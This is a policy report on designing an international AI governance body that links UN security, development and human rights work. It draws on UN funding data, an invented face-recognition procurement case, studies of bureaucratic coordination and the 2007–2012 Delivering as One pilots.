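# Designing an international AI body that joins security, development and human rights: the evidence from UN coherence reforms

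## The three portfolios and how the United Nations is organised

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, and its work falls into three fields: peace and security, development, and human rights. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises problems in all three. Separate UN offices deal with these problems, and no office can ensure that a single decision takes account of a security finding, a development programme and a human rights objection. The UN has spent about two decades trying to get its agencies to act together on other subjects, and those efforts provide a good deal of evidence for designing an international AI body that could do this. Understanding that evidence requires some knowledge of who in the UN answers to whom, and who pays.

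A portfolio is one of the three fields together with the agencies, staff and budgets that serve it. The UN calls it a pillar. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), for instance, foreign ministers of developing countries and China pledged to advance the UN's "three interlinked pillars" in a balanced manner.

Article 55 of the United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, links peace among nations to rising living standards and respect for human rights. But the Charter assigns the three fields to different organs. The Security Council, where five of the fifteen members hold a veto, deals with peace and security. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, is responsible for development and human rights, with the Economic and Social Council working under it. Article 65 provides a limited link between the two councils. The Economic and Social Council "may furnish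 information" to the Security Council and must assist it on request.

### What AI puts into each portfolio

The security portfolio covers the use of AI by armies to pick targets and steer drones, and by hackers to find and exploit software flaws. It also covers loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they can no longer stop or correct it. The UN's political leadership has begun to treat the military uses as urgent. In the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative* (2026), a progress report on the current reform drive, Secretary-General António Guterres names the military use of drones and AI among the reasons for rethinking how the UN keeps the peace.

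The problem for the development portfolio is that many countries have too little access to AI. Building and running AI systems takes computing power, data and trained people, and a few countries have most of all three. The heads of the UN's agencies noted in 2025 that digital investment was going to a limited number of countries, according to the *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026). A ministry of health that cannot afford the computing power, or has nobody who can judge what a supplier is selling, gets little from AI, however good the technology is.

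The human rights portfolio covers surveillance and discrimination. Cameras with face-matching software let a government follow people it could never have afforded to follow with police officers. Discrimination often comes from the training data. A system trained on few faces or records from one group makes more mistakes about that group, whose members can then lose a payment or spend a night in a cell.

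The UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), to which more than forty UN bodies contributed, calls for AI governance based on international human rights law, investment in computing power and skills for poorer countries, and a "dual action" approach to safety risks and development opportunities. Dual action is difficult when the risk and the opportunity come from the same AI system. Often one UN office sees a government's planned purchase as an opportunity while another sees it as a danger.

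### Why the Secretary-General cannot simply decide

In most of the UN, the Secretary-General has no power to remedy this by calling the offices together, hearing them out and giving an order.

Article 97 of the Charter makes the Secretary-General "chief administrative officer of the Organization", and Article 101 lets him appoint its staff. In practice his authority covers the Secretariat, which includes the headquarters departments for political affairs and peacekeeping, the counter-terrorism office and the human rights office in Geneva. Guterres describes the Secretariat as under his "direct responsibility". It accounts for about a quarter of UN system spending. The system has more than 140 entities, and most of the development portfolio lies outside the Secretariat.

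The Secretary-General has the least authority over the specialized agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for communications, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Each has its own founding treaty and its own member states, which elect its head and its governing board, the group of states that approves the agency's programme and budget. Articles 58 and 63 of the UN Charter allow the UN to consult these agencies and make recommendations to them, and Article 64 allows it to arrange to receive their reports, but none of these articles allows it to give them instructions.

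Rewriting the UN Charter's articles is close to impossible. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of all members, including every permanent member of the Security Council. States have adopted amendments three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971, and each time they changed only the number of seats or votes in a UN organ. A future AI body created under Article 59, which lets the UN start negotiations for new specialized agencies, would by default be one more agency to which the UN can only make recommendations. States would have to write any stronger UN authority over it into the body's own treaty or its agreement with the UN.

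Funds and programmes are closer to the Secretary-General. The most important one here is the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs projects in most poor countries. The General Assembly created it, and the Secretary-General appoints its head with the Assembly's consent. But UNDP also has a governing board and depends on voluntary contributions. Organisations of this kind have no mandatory income, according to United Nations (2024) accounts. A head who obeyed the Secretary-General against the wishes of the board and donors would soon have little money for programmes.

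Governments are also responsible for this. The same governments sit on the various boards, but they are often represented by different ministries, sending telecommunications officials to ITU, education officials to UNESCO and diplomats to the Security Council. Guterres, a former prime minister, remarks in the reform report that whole-of-government positions "are not easy to secure". Governments have also rejected the most direct remedy. In 2017 Guterres proposed one joint board for the agencies headquartered in New York. Hendra (2026) recounts in *Cut to the Quick* that this was the only one of Guterres's proposals for the development agencies that year that member states did not support. Hendra is a former UN official who worked on that reform, so he is not neutral about its merits, but the refusal is undisputed. Guterres argued for a single board again in 2026.

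The Chief Executives Board remains at the top. It is a regular meeting of the heads of the UN's agencies, chaired by the Secretary-General, and describes itself as "a coordinating body". It agrees common messages and approaches but has no say over any member's budget.

### Where the money comes from

The UN system took in $68.3 billion in 2024, according to *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026). A fifth, $13.8 billion, came from assessed contributions, the membership dues that states are legally required to pay. A formula based on capacity to pay sets each state's share of the UN's regular budget, from 0.001 per cent to a ceiling of 22 per cent, which only the United States reaches. Another $5.3 billion was voluntary money that agencies could spend as they saw fit, and a similar sum came from fees and other activities. The largest part, $41.4 billion, was earmarked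 funding, voluntary money that the donor ties to a named agency, project or theme.

Earmarking does more to keep the portfolios apart than any clause in the Charter. Suppose that one donor's grant for digital identity cards makes up most of an agency's budget in some country, and that the UN human rights office then objects to the cards. The agency's country head cannot move the money to schools, and must either carry on or return the money and dismiss staff. UNDP received $4.6 billion in earmarked contributions in 2025, compared with a total income of $5.3 billion the year before. Hendra cites research by two institutes, Cepei and IDOS, which found that only 12 per cent of funding for the UN's development work is core voluntary money overseen by the boards. Even a single joint board, had states accepted one, would therefore have governed only a small part of the spending.

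A pooled fund is meant to counter this. Several donors pay into one account, and a joint decision allocates the money among agencies, which gives them a reason to plan together. States and agencies agreed on a target of 30 per cent for such funding in the Funding Compact, a set of mutual promises about how donors give and how agencies account for the money. In 2025 pooled money made up less than 9 per cent of the UN system's revenue. Contributions to inter-agency pooled funds fell by 13 per cent in 2023, the second yearly decline in a row (United Nations, 2025).

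Assessed contributions, which donors cannot tie to particular projects, pay for the core of the Secretariat. For 2026 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion, 9 per cent less than the year before, with 21 per cent fewer posts. Member states are legally required to pay their dues, but unpaid dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping together rose from $3.4 billion in 2022 to $6.6 billion in April 2026. The United States owes most of the arrears to the regular budget, and it has offered to pay a good part of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General carries out nine reforms that Washington has chosen. In effect, a large enough payer can attach conditions to assessed contributions too.

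The three portfolios also differ greatly in size. The UN reports its spending under humanitarian aid ($27.2 billion in 2024), development ($21.3 billion), peace operations ($8.7 billion) and a mixed category of global and specialized work ($8.8 billion), with no separate category for human rights. Funding cuts have since forced the human rights office to shed 300 jobs, reduce its presence in 17 countries and carry out fewer than half as many monitoring missions in 2025 as in 2024. If offices used their budgets to bargain over AI projects, the human rights side would have almost no leverage.

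UN80, the reform drive that Guterres launched in March 2025, aims to cut costs and old mandates and to merge or rearrange agencies. Results so far are modest. Global Bar Magazine's *FN-reformen* (2026) reports that the General Assembly has decided to merge two of the UN's training bodies from January 2027, despite criticism from some member states. Guterres also invited governments to suggest structural changes, but by May 2026 he had received no formal response. His term ends on 31 December, and the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor in early December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the next secretary-general will want to continue the reform.

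### Collation, coordination and integration

Officials tend to use the word "coordination" for three different things, which causes most of the confusion about whether UN reforms have worked.

Collation puts separate agencies' activities into one list, report or database without changing the activities. An example is the searchable hub of more than 700 AI initiatives that UN agencies launched in 2025. It may help someone avoid starting a duplicate project, but it does not oblige anyone to drop an existing one.

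Coordination goes further because agencies adjust their timing or tasks to avoid clashes, while each keeps its own aims and decisions. One example is the UN80 plan for relief agencies to share purchasing, warehouses and transport. The UN describes these supply chains as "under integration", and the savings may be large, but the agencies are sharing only logistics, and no finding about security or human rights changes what a development agency does.

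Integration, in the sense that matters for AI, means that a finding from one portfolio changes a decision or a budget in another. For example, a report of torture in police stations would lead a development agency to stop paying for police computers. Any reform can be tested against this definition. Joint statements, shared offices and committees with members from every agency do not meet it by themselves. They may help bring integration about, but that has to be checked case by case.

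The test shows little when applied to a single decision. An official who weighs an objection honestly and rejects it for good reason will fail, and one who gives in to a foolish objection will pass. The test is much better over many decisions, because if no objection ever changes anything, it is hard to believe that anybody is weighing them.

### An invented case: the face-matching request

A state of ten million people ended a civil war three years ago. Its government asks the UN to help it buy a $40 million AI system that matches faces to the photographs in the national identity register. The register covers eight million people, and most of the missing two million live in the region that the rebels used to hold. Welfare offices would use the system to pay war widows and displaced families, many of whom have lost their papers. The police would use it to look for wanted people in pictures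 from street cameras.

These uses differ technically. A welfare claimant gives a name, so the system compares one face with one record. The police start without a name, so the system compares one face with all eight million records. If the system wrongly declared a match once in every 100,000 comparisons, an impostor at the welfare office would have one chance in 100,000 of getting through, while a single police search would produce about eighty false matches (8,000,000 ÷ 100,000). The welfare office worries instead that the system will fail to recognise some rightful claimants, who will then go unpaid. The supplier is offering both functions as one package, though it could sell them separately.

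UNDP's country director wants to fund the purchase. A donor has offered $30 million, earmarked for digital identity, and the offer expires in six months. Without the system, about 600,000 people will probably wait two more years for their payments.

The UN human rights office objects. Its staff have found that the system makes five times as many errors on faces from the minority living in the former rebel region. During the war, the police used extracts from the register to find and detain people from that region. The country has no data protection law, and its courts have never ruled against the police.

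The security side is split. Police advisers in the UN political mission that monitors the peace agreement favour the system, because armed men still attack road checkpoints and the police cannot identify them. The mission's mediators oppose it because former rebel commanders have told them they will stop handing in weapons if the police obtain their fighters' facial data. The mission's cyber specialist adds that a stolen copy of the register would serve as a target list, and that people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

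Each office can act without the others. UNDP's director can sign a project with the government, the human rights office can publish its finding, and the mission can send its divided opinion to New York. The resident coordinator, the UN's senior development official in the country, can raise the matter in the country team, made up of the heads of all the UN agencies working there. If the UN takes too long, the government can buy the whole package from the supplier on credit, without conditions.

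## Why public agencies fail to coordinate: five studies

National governments have long struggled to get their own offices to agree on a decision. Researchers have better data on them than on the UN, including records from nearly half a million Indian villages, results from a laboratory game played for money, and auditors' accounts of what it cost to merge ministries. A prime minister has far more power over ministries than the Secretary-General has over agencies, so the coordination problems of national governments will probably be at least as bad in the UN.

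### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, promised the city of Oakland, California, about $23 million in grants and loans. The biggest projects were an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. The agency hoped to create some 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents, so it required employers who benefited to submit a plan for hiring them. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, mostly on a motorway overpass and architects' fees, and very few residents had found work.

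In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, the political scientists Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) traced what had happened. Almost everybody supported the aim, the money was available, and they found no one to blame. The difficulty was that so many people had to agree, among them federal officials, the port, an airline and the city, and that their agreements then had to be maintained. The book calls this "the complexity of joint action", a phrase central to the argument of a later review, *The EDA in Oakland*.

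Pressman and Wildavsky counted about 70 clearances, each an agreement required from one office before a joint action can go ahead. If each office says yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 70 say yes is *p*^70. With *p* at 0.99, this is about 0.49, so a programme that every office is almost certain to approve still has less than an even chance of getting all 70 approvals. With *p* at 0.95, it is about 0.03.

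The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that real officials ask again when refused. If an office agrees nine times in ten and the applicant may ask three times, the chance of three refusals is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Each step then succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and the whole chain of 70 steps about 93 per cent.

| Chance of a yes at each request | All 70 agree at the first request | All 70 agree within three requests |
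|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 3% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 93% |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 57% |

Bowen also pointed out that officials bundle many clearances into one package, win over a few important offices first so that the rest follow, and drop the parts of a plan that attract the most opposition. If bundling turns the 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 90 per cent chance of approval, the chance that all of them pass at the first request rises from 0.06 per cent to 35 per cent.

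So the same model can make success look hopeless or nearly certain, depending on what one assumes about persistence. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed the whole exchange and found no empirical basis for the probabilities, since nobody had measured how often an office agrees. The Oakland study also covers only a single case, which became famous because it failed. The arithmetic is useful for seeing how quickly small doubts add up, but it can't predict whether a given programme will work.

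Bowen's reply also has a weakness. Asking again helps when an office is busy or hesitant, but not when it has a settled reason to object. The human rights office in the face-matching case ought to give the same answer to the third request as to the first.

Repeated requests also take time. If each clearance takes two weeks, 70 consecutive clearances take 140 weeks, and Bowen's repeated requests, each with a 90 per cent chance of approval, add about 15 more. The donor's offer in the face-matching case lapses after 26 weeks, enough time for thirteen consecutive clearances. If all the offices review the proposal at once, 70 clearances take only as long as the slowest one. An AI body that needs many agreements would therefore save a lot of time by seeking them at the same time, with a common deadline.

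### Checking a draft only for harm to oneself

*Policy-Making in the German Federal Bureaucracy* (1975), by the German social scientists Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, examines how an office responds when asked to agree, which a count of clearances leaves out. Article 65 of the German constitution lets each minister run a ministry independently within the chancellor's general guidelines, so the federal government resembles the UN more than most governments do.

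Mayntz and Scharpf described a routine in which a small section in one ministry drafts a policy with its own task in mind and sends the draft to the other ministries that the policy affects. Each of those ministries checks only whether the draft would damage its own programmes, budget or clients. If so, it objects and the section amends the draft; if not, it signs. Mayntz and Scharpf called this negative coordination. They saw positive coordination much less often, in which the offices pool their options and look for the combination that does the most good overall.

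Negative coordination prevents collisions and takes little effort, but it also keeps some ideas from ever being proposed. If a policy has a hundred possible versions, and each office consulted strikes out 30% of the versions still left because they would hurt it somehow, about 17 survive after five offices (100 × 0.7^5) and about three after ten. The survivors are usually the versions that change least. Scharpf later argued formally that the room for change shrinks as the number of offices with a veto grows.

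In the face-matching purchase, for example, UNDP drafts a project to buy the whole package, and the human rights office and the mission's mediators object. Either the project is dropped and the widows keep waiting, or UNDP adds some reassuring paragraphs and signs anyway. The obvious third option is to buy only the welfare function, test it again on minority faces before anyone's payment depends on it, and keep the police off the system. But no office is responsible for looking for that option, because each has been asked only whether it can accept UNDP's draft.

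This kind of veto can meet the test for integration set out earlier, since a human rights finding does change a development decision, but stopping something is the poorest way to meet it.

Positive coordination is rare because it takes so much work. If five offices each have four options, an official who checks each option separately has 20 to consider, while one who compares every combination has 1,024. Nobody does that for every project, and an AI body that tried would be overwhelmed. It makes sense to reserve positive coordination for the few decisions where the stakes are high and the options can still change.

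Mayntz and Scharpf drew on work inside one government around 1970 and relied largely on what officials told them. They did not measure how much worse the resulting policies were. Their account has lasted because officials elsewhere recognise it, which is soft evidence for it.

### One boss or several

There is much firmer quantitative evidence on a different problem, officials who answer to more than one superior. This problem matters for the UN because its 2018 reform relies on dual accountability, under which an agency's country head answers to both the agency and the resident coordinator.

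India's rural employment guarantee scheme, the largest employment programme in the world, offers rural households paid work, mostly on public works. How well it runs depends heavily on block development officers, who each manage an area of roughly a hundred villages called a block. Elected state politicians press these officers to deliver. The commission that draws the politicians' constituencies ignores block boundaries, so some blocks lie within one constituency, while others are split between two or more and their officers face pressure from several politicians.

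Gulzar and Pasquale (2017), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, used this accidental mismatch of boundaries as a natural experiment. Their data covered about 465,000 villages in 5,460 blocks, of which 2,076 straddled a constituency boundary. Because the two groups of blocks might differ in other ways, they compared villages within the same constituency, some in blocks represented by one politician and some in blocks shared with other politicians. This held the politician's energy, party and ability constant. They then narrowed the comparison to villages within 25 kilometres of the border between the two types of block, where land, roads and schools should be much alike. They detected no difference between the two sides on fourteen groups of census measures.

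The programme ran about 10 per cent better where the officer answered to one politician. In the main estimates, villages in blocks shared by more than one politician had roughly 7 to 12 per cent fewer days of work and fewer people employed. The paper's appendix estimates the loss at about 1,000 workdays per village cluster, worth some $2,400 in wages.

That conversion seems to overstate the loss. The headline estimates are in logarithms, so they measure proportional gaps and give a lot of weight to places where the scheme is small. When Gulzar and Pasquale counted workdays directly, the narrower comparison gave a loss of about 840 days out of an average of 13,000, and the broader one gave a loss of 170, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All the estimates show a loss, but its size in workdays is less certain than the 10 per cent figure suggests.

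Two things may explain why a second supervisor makes things worse. Each politician can leave the work to the other, and neither can claim full credit if the scheme succeeds, so each may put in less effort, and their combined effort may be less than one politician would have made alone. The officer may also receive contradictory instructions. Gulzar and Pasquale favour the first explanation, citing evidence that the gap between having one supervisor and two shrinks where politicians can claim credit for the improvement.

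A newer study, *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), used the same mismatch of boundaries in India but found that areas with more politicians had more new firms, lower unemployment and more economic activity. Both results could be right, because a works programme needs a politician to push officials to act, while a new firm mostly needs officials to stay out of its way, and an entrepreneur obstructed by one politician may get help from another. This explanation is a guess, and the two studies measure different things. If it is correct, having several politicians in charge makes programmes harder to deliver but helps protect people from a single powerful one.

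An AI body needs someone who can get the widows paid and someone who can stop the police from misusing the register. The Indian evidence gives no reason to expect one reporting line to serve both purposes. It also doesn't test the UN's arrangement. Two Indian politicians want much the same thing from the officer, which is more work for their voters. An agency's headquarters and a resident coordinator may want different things, which would make contradictory instructions a bigger danger.

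### Rivalry over credit and money

If credit motivates politicians, it may motivate agencies too. Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016) modelled this in *Turf Wars* and tested the model in a laboratory. They count withholding information as one tactic, but they study the broader choice of whether an agency that holds a task lets another agency take part at all.

In the model one player, the originator, starts with a project. The originator can keep it, hand it over entirely, or share it with a partner. Whoever has the project then decides whether to work, which costs a fixed amount. A player's reward has two parts. One depends on the project's total output, whoever produced it. The other is a prize for coming out ahead, which stands for credit, promotion or the next grant. In symbols, a player who shares the project receives

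*m* × (total output) + β × (total output) × (share of the prize) − (cost of working),

where *m* is the weight on the common result and β the weight on the prize. A player's share of the prize is half of one plus the difference between that player's output and the other's. An originator who keeps the project wins the whole prize, but of a smaller output.

Values from the experiment show how the originator's choice depends on the proportion of the reward tied to winning the prize. The total reward is 380 points per unit of output, working costs 220 points, and the originator can produce 0.75 units and the partner 0.95. If 80 per cent of the reward depends on winning, an originator who keeps the project earns about 36 points and one who shares it earns about 51, so sharing is better for the originator. If the figure rises to 95 per cent, keeping the project earns 58 points and sharing it earns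 42, so the originator keeps it. The two players then earn 65 points together, instead of the 206 they would have earned by sharing.

In 2013, 192 people played 60 rounds of this game at Columbia University, with new partners each round and real money paid at the end. Originators of middling productivity, like the one above, kept the project at most 8 per cent of the time when the prize made up 80 per cent or less of the reward. When it made up 95 per cent, they kept the project 84 per cent of the time. Pairs in that condition earned 31 per cent of what the two most productive players could have earned. They would have earned 73 per cent if they had shared the project and both worked.

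Unlike originators of middling strength, weak and strong ones kept the project to themselves at most 9 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the prize. A weak originator gains a lot from the partner's work, and a strong one expects to win a good part of the prize even if it shares the project. An agency that could just about manage alone has the most reason to keep others out. UNDP seems to be in that position with the face-matching grant.

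Removing competition would not have helped. When the prize was only 15 per cent of the reward, players had no selfish reason to work, and many of them didn't. Pairs did best when the prize was a fairly large share of the reward but not all of it.

Players in the laboratory game could not bargain or make promises, and they all wanted more of the same output. The human rights office and UNDP, by contrast, disagree about what a good outcome would be, and adjusting credit will not settle that. The game does isolate the part of a conflict that comes from rewards. Herrera and colleagues recount a real case of such conflict from the US drug enforcement agency, which used to allocate money for undercover purchases according to each region's past arrests. This gave regional offices a reason to withhold leads about networks that crossed regional lines. When the agency set up joint task forces, the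 regions were reluctant to lend them their best agents.

Earmarked funding gives UN agencies a similar incentive, because the agency that receives the money gets the credit. One remedy based on the model is to award the prize only if the joint result reaches a set standard. This does not require anyone to become more generous, but Herrera and colleagues note that it could discourage some players from working, and they did not test the remedy.

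### Merging the agencies

Many reformers see all this as a reason to merge the quarrelling agencies. The best-known attempt came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Berg (2013), an economist who studies information sharing, supporters of a new US Department of Homeland Security argued that agencies had failed to pass on what they knew, partly because each wanted the credit for stopping a threat. In 2002 Congress merged 22 agencies into the department.

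That merger left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information with each other had been a large part of the complaint. Congress also reorganised the agencies far more thoroughly than it reorganised itself. In 2004 the national commission on the attacks counted 88 congressional committees and subcommittees with some authority over the new department, and urged Congress to concentrate the job in one committee in each chamber. Both chambers gave homeland security a committee of its own, but other committees kept much of their old authority, so the head of the department still answered to dozens of overseers. States would repeat this problem if they merged UN agencies but left the old governing boards in place.

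Nobody can observe how safe the United States would have been without the merger, so its effect on safety is unknown. Herrera and colleagues give a reason to doubt that merging agencies ends their rivalry. Competition can be fiercer within an organisation than between organisations, because colleagues compete for the same promotions. The CIA's two main branches, for example, were rivals for decades.

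Britain, where a prime minister can create or abolish a ministry very quickly, has better evidence on cost. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 reorganisations of central government between May 2005 and June 2009. It estimated that the 51 it surveyed had a gross cost of £780 million, or about £15 million each. No ministry had set measures for tracking the benefits. Of the 25 departments Britain had created since 1980, 13 no longer existed, while the United States had created two in the same period and kept both.

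White and Dunleavy (2010), in *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, interviewed 34 officials and experts and arrived at a similar minimum of £15 million for a brand-new department's first year. The environment and food ministry cost over £30 million and the work and pensions ministry almost £175 million. Raising the pay of merged staff to match that of their new colleagues could account for most of such a cost. The energy and climate ministry had one night to prepare. New departments took about two years to settle and three or more to begin producing the expected gains.

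Part of that expense comes from haste, which a planned merger could avoid. Even so, White and Dunleavy concluded that governments can often get better coordination without moving departments around. But they thought the work and pensions ministry, the most expensive on their list, made good administrative sense. Johnstone (2019) reported in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* that the same institute later estimated the total at up to £34 million, including £19 million in lost productivity.

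Britain's 2020 merger of its foreign and development ministries bears directly on the UN's problem because it joined two portfolios, in the hope that diplomacy and aid would work together. The merger cost at least £24.7 million over its first three financial years, not counting lost productivity, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of FCO and DFID* (2024). The auditors found some benefits from the integrated approach. But Civil Service World reported that the ministry did not know the full cost and had chosen not to track the benefits systematically. The number of expert development adviser posts also fell by 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022, though the merger may not account for the whole drop, since Britain cut its aid budget in those years.

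The loss of advisers is worrying because integration needs people whose development or human rights findings are good enough to change other officials' minds. A merger that thins out those people makes the remaining officials easier to coordinate, but leaves fewer findings for them to act on together. In any UN merger along these lines, the human rights office would be the one at risk because it is tiny next to UNDP.

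In 2010 the National Audit Office sensibly proposed that most staff stay where they were for two years while ministers worked through changed reporting lines and a small support team. Only after that would there be a review of whether a full merger was worthwhile. A new AI body could start the same way.

### When overlap is worth having

All five studies treat divided responsibility as a problem. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that it can also be a safeguard. Engineers give a car two brake circuits because both are unlikely to fail at once, and Landau thought that governments should sometimes have two agencies doing the same job for the same reason. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of public transport in three American urban areas, found that rival agencies could usefully expose flaws in each other's plans, though the sample was small and came from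 a single field. Agarwal and Shah defend the idea in *Gains from messy regulatory footprints* (2026), which disputes the usual view in India that every activity should have one clearly designated regulator.

Overlap between offices can make it less likely that a danger is missed. Suppose each office misses one in five real dangers in AI systems. Three offices that look independently would all miss the same danger only once in 125 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). For a danger like loss of control, where a single miss might be very harmful, that is a large gain from adding two teams.

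The offices must be independent, because if all three rely on the supplier's own accuracy figures, they will probably make the same mistake. Overlapping offices are good at finding dangers, but they can also block many sound projects. Suppose that each office raises a false alarm over one sound project in five, and that any alarm stops a project. Then only about half of the sound projects get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). An alarm should therefore trigger a prompt decision by somebody with the authority to make it, rather than act as a veto.

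### Four causes in one purchase

The studies identify separate reasons why the offices in the face-matching case might fail to act together. A reformer would need to know which one applies, because the remedies differ.

Clearances cause delay, often visible as a proposal that has wide support but no signatures. Agencies can reduce the delay by bundling the agreements, working on them at the same time and setting a deadline. Having several bosses leads to drift or contradiction. When headquarters tells the UNDP country director to put the donor's deadline first, and the resident coordinator says the country team must agree first, the director reasonably waits. Preventing this requires a rule on whose instruction prevails on which question. Rivalry over credit and money affects when agencies share information, so the human rights office learns the terms of the contract only after UNDP has signed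 it. More meetings will not solve that problem, but a grant that the donor pays out only after a joint decision might.

The cost of reorganisation arises only when somebody tries to solve the other three problems by merging the agencies. The solutions also interfere with one another. A pooled fund weakens rivalry, but its allocation committee adds another clearance. A coordinator with real authority can shorten the queue but adds another boss. Merging UNDP with the human rights office might eventually remove some of the clearances between them, but judging by the British record, the merger would need about two years to settle, and the donor's offer would have lapsed long before then.

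## The Delivering as One pilots, 2007 to 2012

Merging agencies is slow and expensive, so reformers often try to make them cooperate while leaving each one as it is. From 2007 the UN tried this in eight countries under the name Delivering as One. It merged no agencies for the pilots and gave nobody the power to command them.

The idea for the pilots goes back to a 2005 UN summit, where world leaders asked for a stronger senior UN official in each country and a common system of management, planning and monitoring. They also invited Secretary-General Kofi Annan to propose more tightly managed agencies for development, humanitarian aid and the environment. Annan appointed a high-level panel, whose members included the serving prime ministers of Pakistan, Mozambique and Norway. Peace and security was outside the panel's remit, and human rights was not one of its three named fields. The pilots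 therefore provide a lot of evidence about joining agencies within the development portfolio, but much less about joining security, development and human rights.

In November 2006 the panel recommended that the UN in each country have one leader, one programme, one budget and, where it made sense, one office. It also proposed new governing and funding arrangements at headquarters. Donor countries and developing countries disagreed about the plan, and each group was divided internally, so the member states never adopted it. But eight governments had already volunteered to try the country-level part: Albania, Cape Verde, Mozambique, Pakistan, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uruguay and Viet Nam. The UN teams in those countries had to work as one under unchanged headquarters rules.

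### What the agencies shared

Before the pilots, a government might deal with more than 20 UN organisations, according to the United Nations' *Independent Evaluation of Delivering as One*, completed in 2012. Each organisation had its own rules for buying, hiring and reporting, and they often competed for money from the same donors.

One Programme was a single plan for the UN's work in a country, agreed with the government. Most countries already had a similar plan, the Development Assistance Framework (now the Cooperation Framework), but many country teams set theirs aside once it was approved. In most pilots, the agencies had planned their projects before the pilot began, so the first One Programmes largely grouped these projects under common headings, which the evaluators called retrofitting. Country teams did not plan together from the start until the second round, which began in about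 2011.

The One Budget was a table of what each agency planned to do, what it would cost, who was paying and how much money was missing. Governments found it useful because it showed them all the UN's work in one place, but by itself it only collated this information.

The funding gap made the One Fund more powerful. Each pilot set up this pooled fund to fill the gap, and a committee of government and UN officials decided which agencies got the money.

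The "One Leader" in each pilot was the resident coordinator, who at the time usually also headed UNDP's office in the country. Other agencies therefore suspected that UNDP would get special treatment. UNDP appointed separate country directors to run its own work, which eased the suspicion but did not end it. A later reform completely separated the job of resident coordinator from that of heading UNDP's office.

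One Office could mean a shared building, but it usually meant shared contracts for fuel, internet or security. Country teams added One Voice, a common public message, during the pilots. The Viet Nam team took One Voice furthest, putting communications staff from five organisations in one room under one manager, who assessed them all using the same system.

The pilots also differed considerably in other ways. Cape Verde had a head start because UNDP, the children's agency UNICEF, the population fund UNFPA and the World Food Programme had already merged their offices there under a single representative. Viet Nam began with a small group of agencies and let others join later. Mozambique, Pakistan and Uruguay gave One Fund money only to programmes that several agencies ran together, while Albania, Cape Verde and Viet Nam had no such rule. A series of national emergencies disrupted the pilot in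 Pakistan.

### How Tanzania decided who got the money

Tanzania had the largest One Fund. A joint steering committee allocated it, according to the United Nations' *Country Information Sheets*, an annex to the evaluation. The top civil servant in the finance ministry and the resident coordinator co-chaired the committee, and the other members came from the government, the UN agencies and the donors.

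In the first phase, the money went to joint programmes, seven at first and eventually eleven, and took this route:

1. The agencies in a joint programme wrote a work plan and budget for the year with their partner ministries.
2. A team drawn from several agencies checked the plan and what the programme had delivered the year before.
3. The heads of the agencies reviewed the result, and the coordinator recommended allocations based on their suggestions.
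4. The steering committee decided.
5. The coordinator passed the decision to a trust fund office at UNDP headquarters, which paid the agencies.
6. The agencies spent part of the money themselves and sent the rest through the national treasury. Some recipients waited at least three months for it.

In 2011 Tanzania replaced the joint programmes with a single four-year plan covering all the UN agencies, with a budget of $777 million. It also changed the payment rule so that an agency received 60 per cent of its allocation at once and the other 40 per cent after delivering work worth half of that first instalment.

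The rule stopped slow agencies from holding on to unspent money. But the evaluators noted that the One Funds measured performance mainly by spending. An AI body would have to avoid copying that, because an agency that paused a project to investigate a human rights objection would spend less than one that ignored it, and so could lose its second instalment.

The resident coordinator's powers were narrow. The coordinator co-chaired the committee, spoke to the government on matters common to all the agencies, and could ask agency heads to account for One Fund money. Committees in all eight pilots decided by consensus. If they failed to agree, the rules left the final decision to the coordinator, but this rarely happened.

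Outside the fund, the coordinator could not give orders to agency heads or redirect their agencies' own money. Agency heads had a say in the coordinator's performance review, but the coordinator had no say in their individual reviews. The UN's guidance on dual accountability made each agency answerable to the coordinator for shared results, but its staff remained answerable only to the agency. A country head who gave up a grant for the sake of the common plan could expect little credit at headquarters.

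In the face-matching case, a coordinator with these powers could not have stopped UNDP from accepting the $30 million. The coordinator's most useful option would have been to offer UNDP pooled money for the welfare function alone, so that UNDP would lose less money by refusing the donor's package. But Tanzania's One Fund, the largest, paid out about $104 million among 19 organisations in its first four years. That is some $26 million a year, less than the single earmarked grant to UNDP.

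### How much money went through the One Funds

Fifteen donors committed $585 million to the eight pilots between 2008 and 2011, partly through a global account that could top up the national funds. Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom provided 83 per cent of the total. By the end of 2011, agencies had received $416 million.

| Pilot country | Paid to agencies by end of 2011 ($ million) | Share paid to funds and programmes such as UNDP and UNICEF |
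|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 103.9 | 68% |
| Viet Nam | 93.8 | 73% |
| Pakistan | 63.6 | 59% |
| Mozambique | 59.0 | 60% |
| Rwanda | 47.1 | 70% |
| Albania | 22.3 | 91% |
| Cape Verde | 13.7 | 38% |
| Uruguay | 12.2 | 55% |

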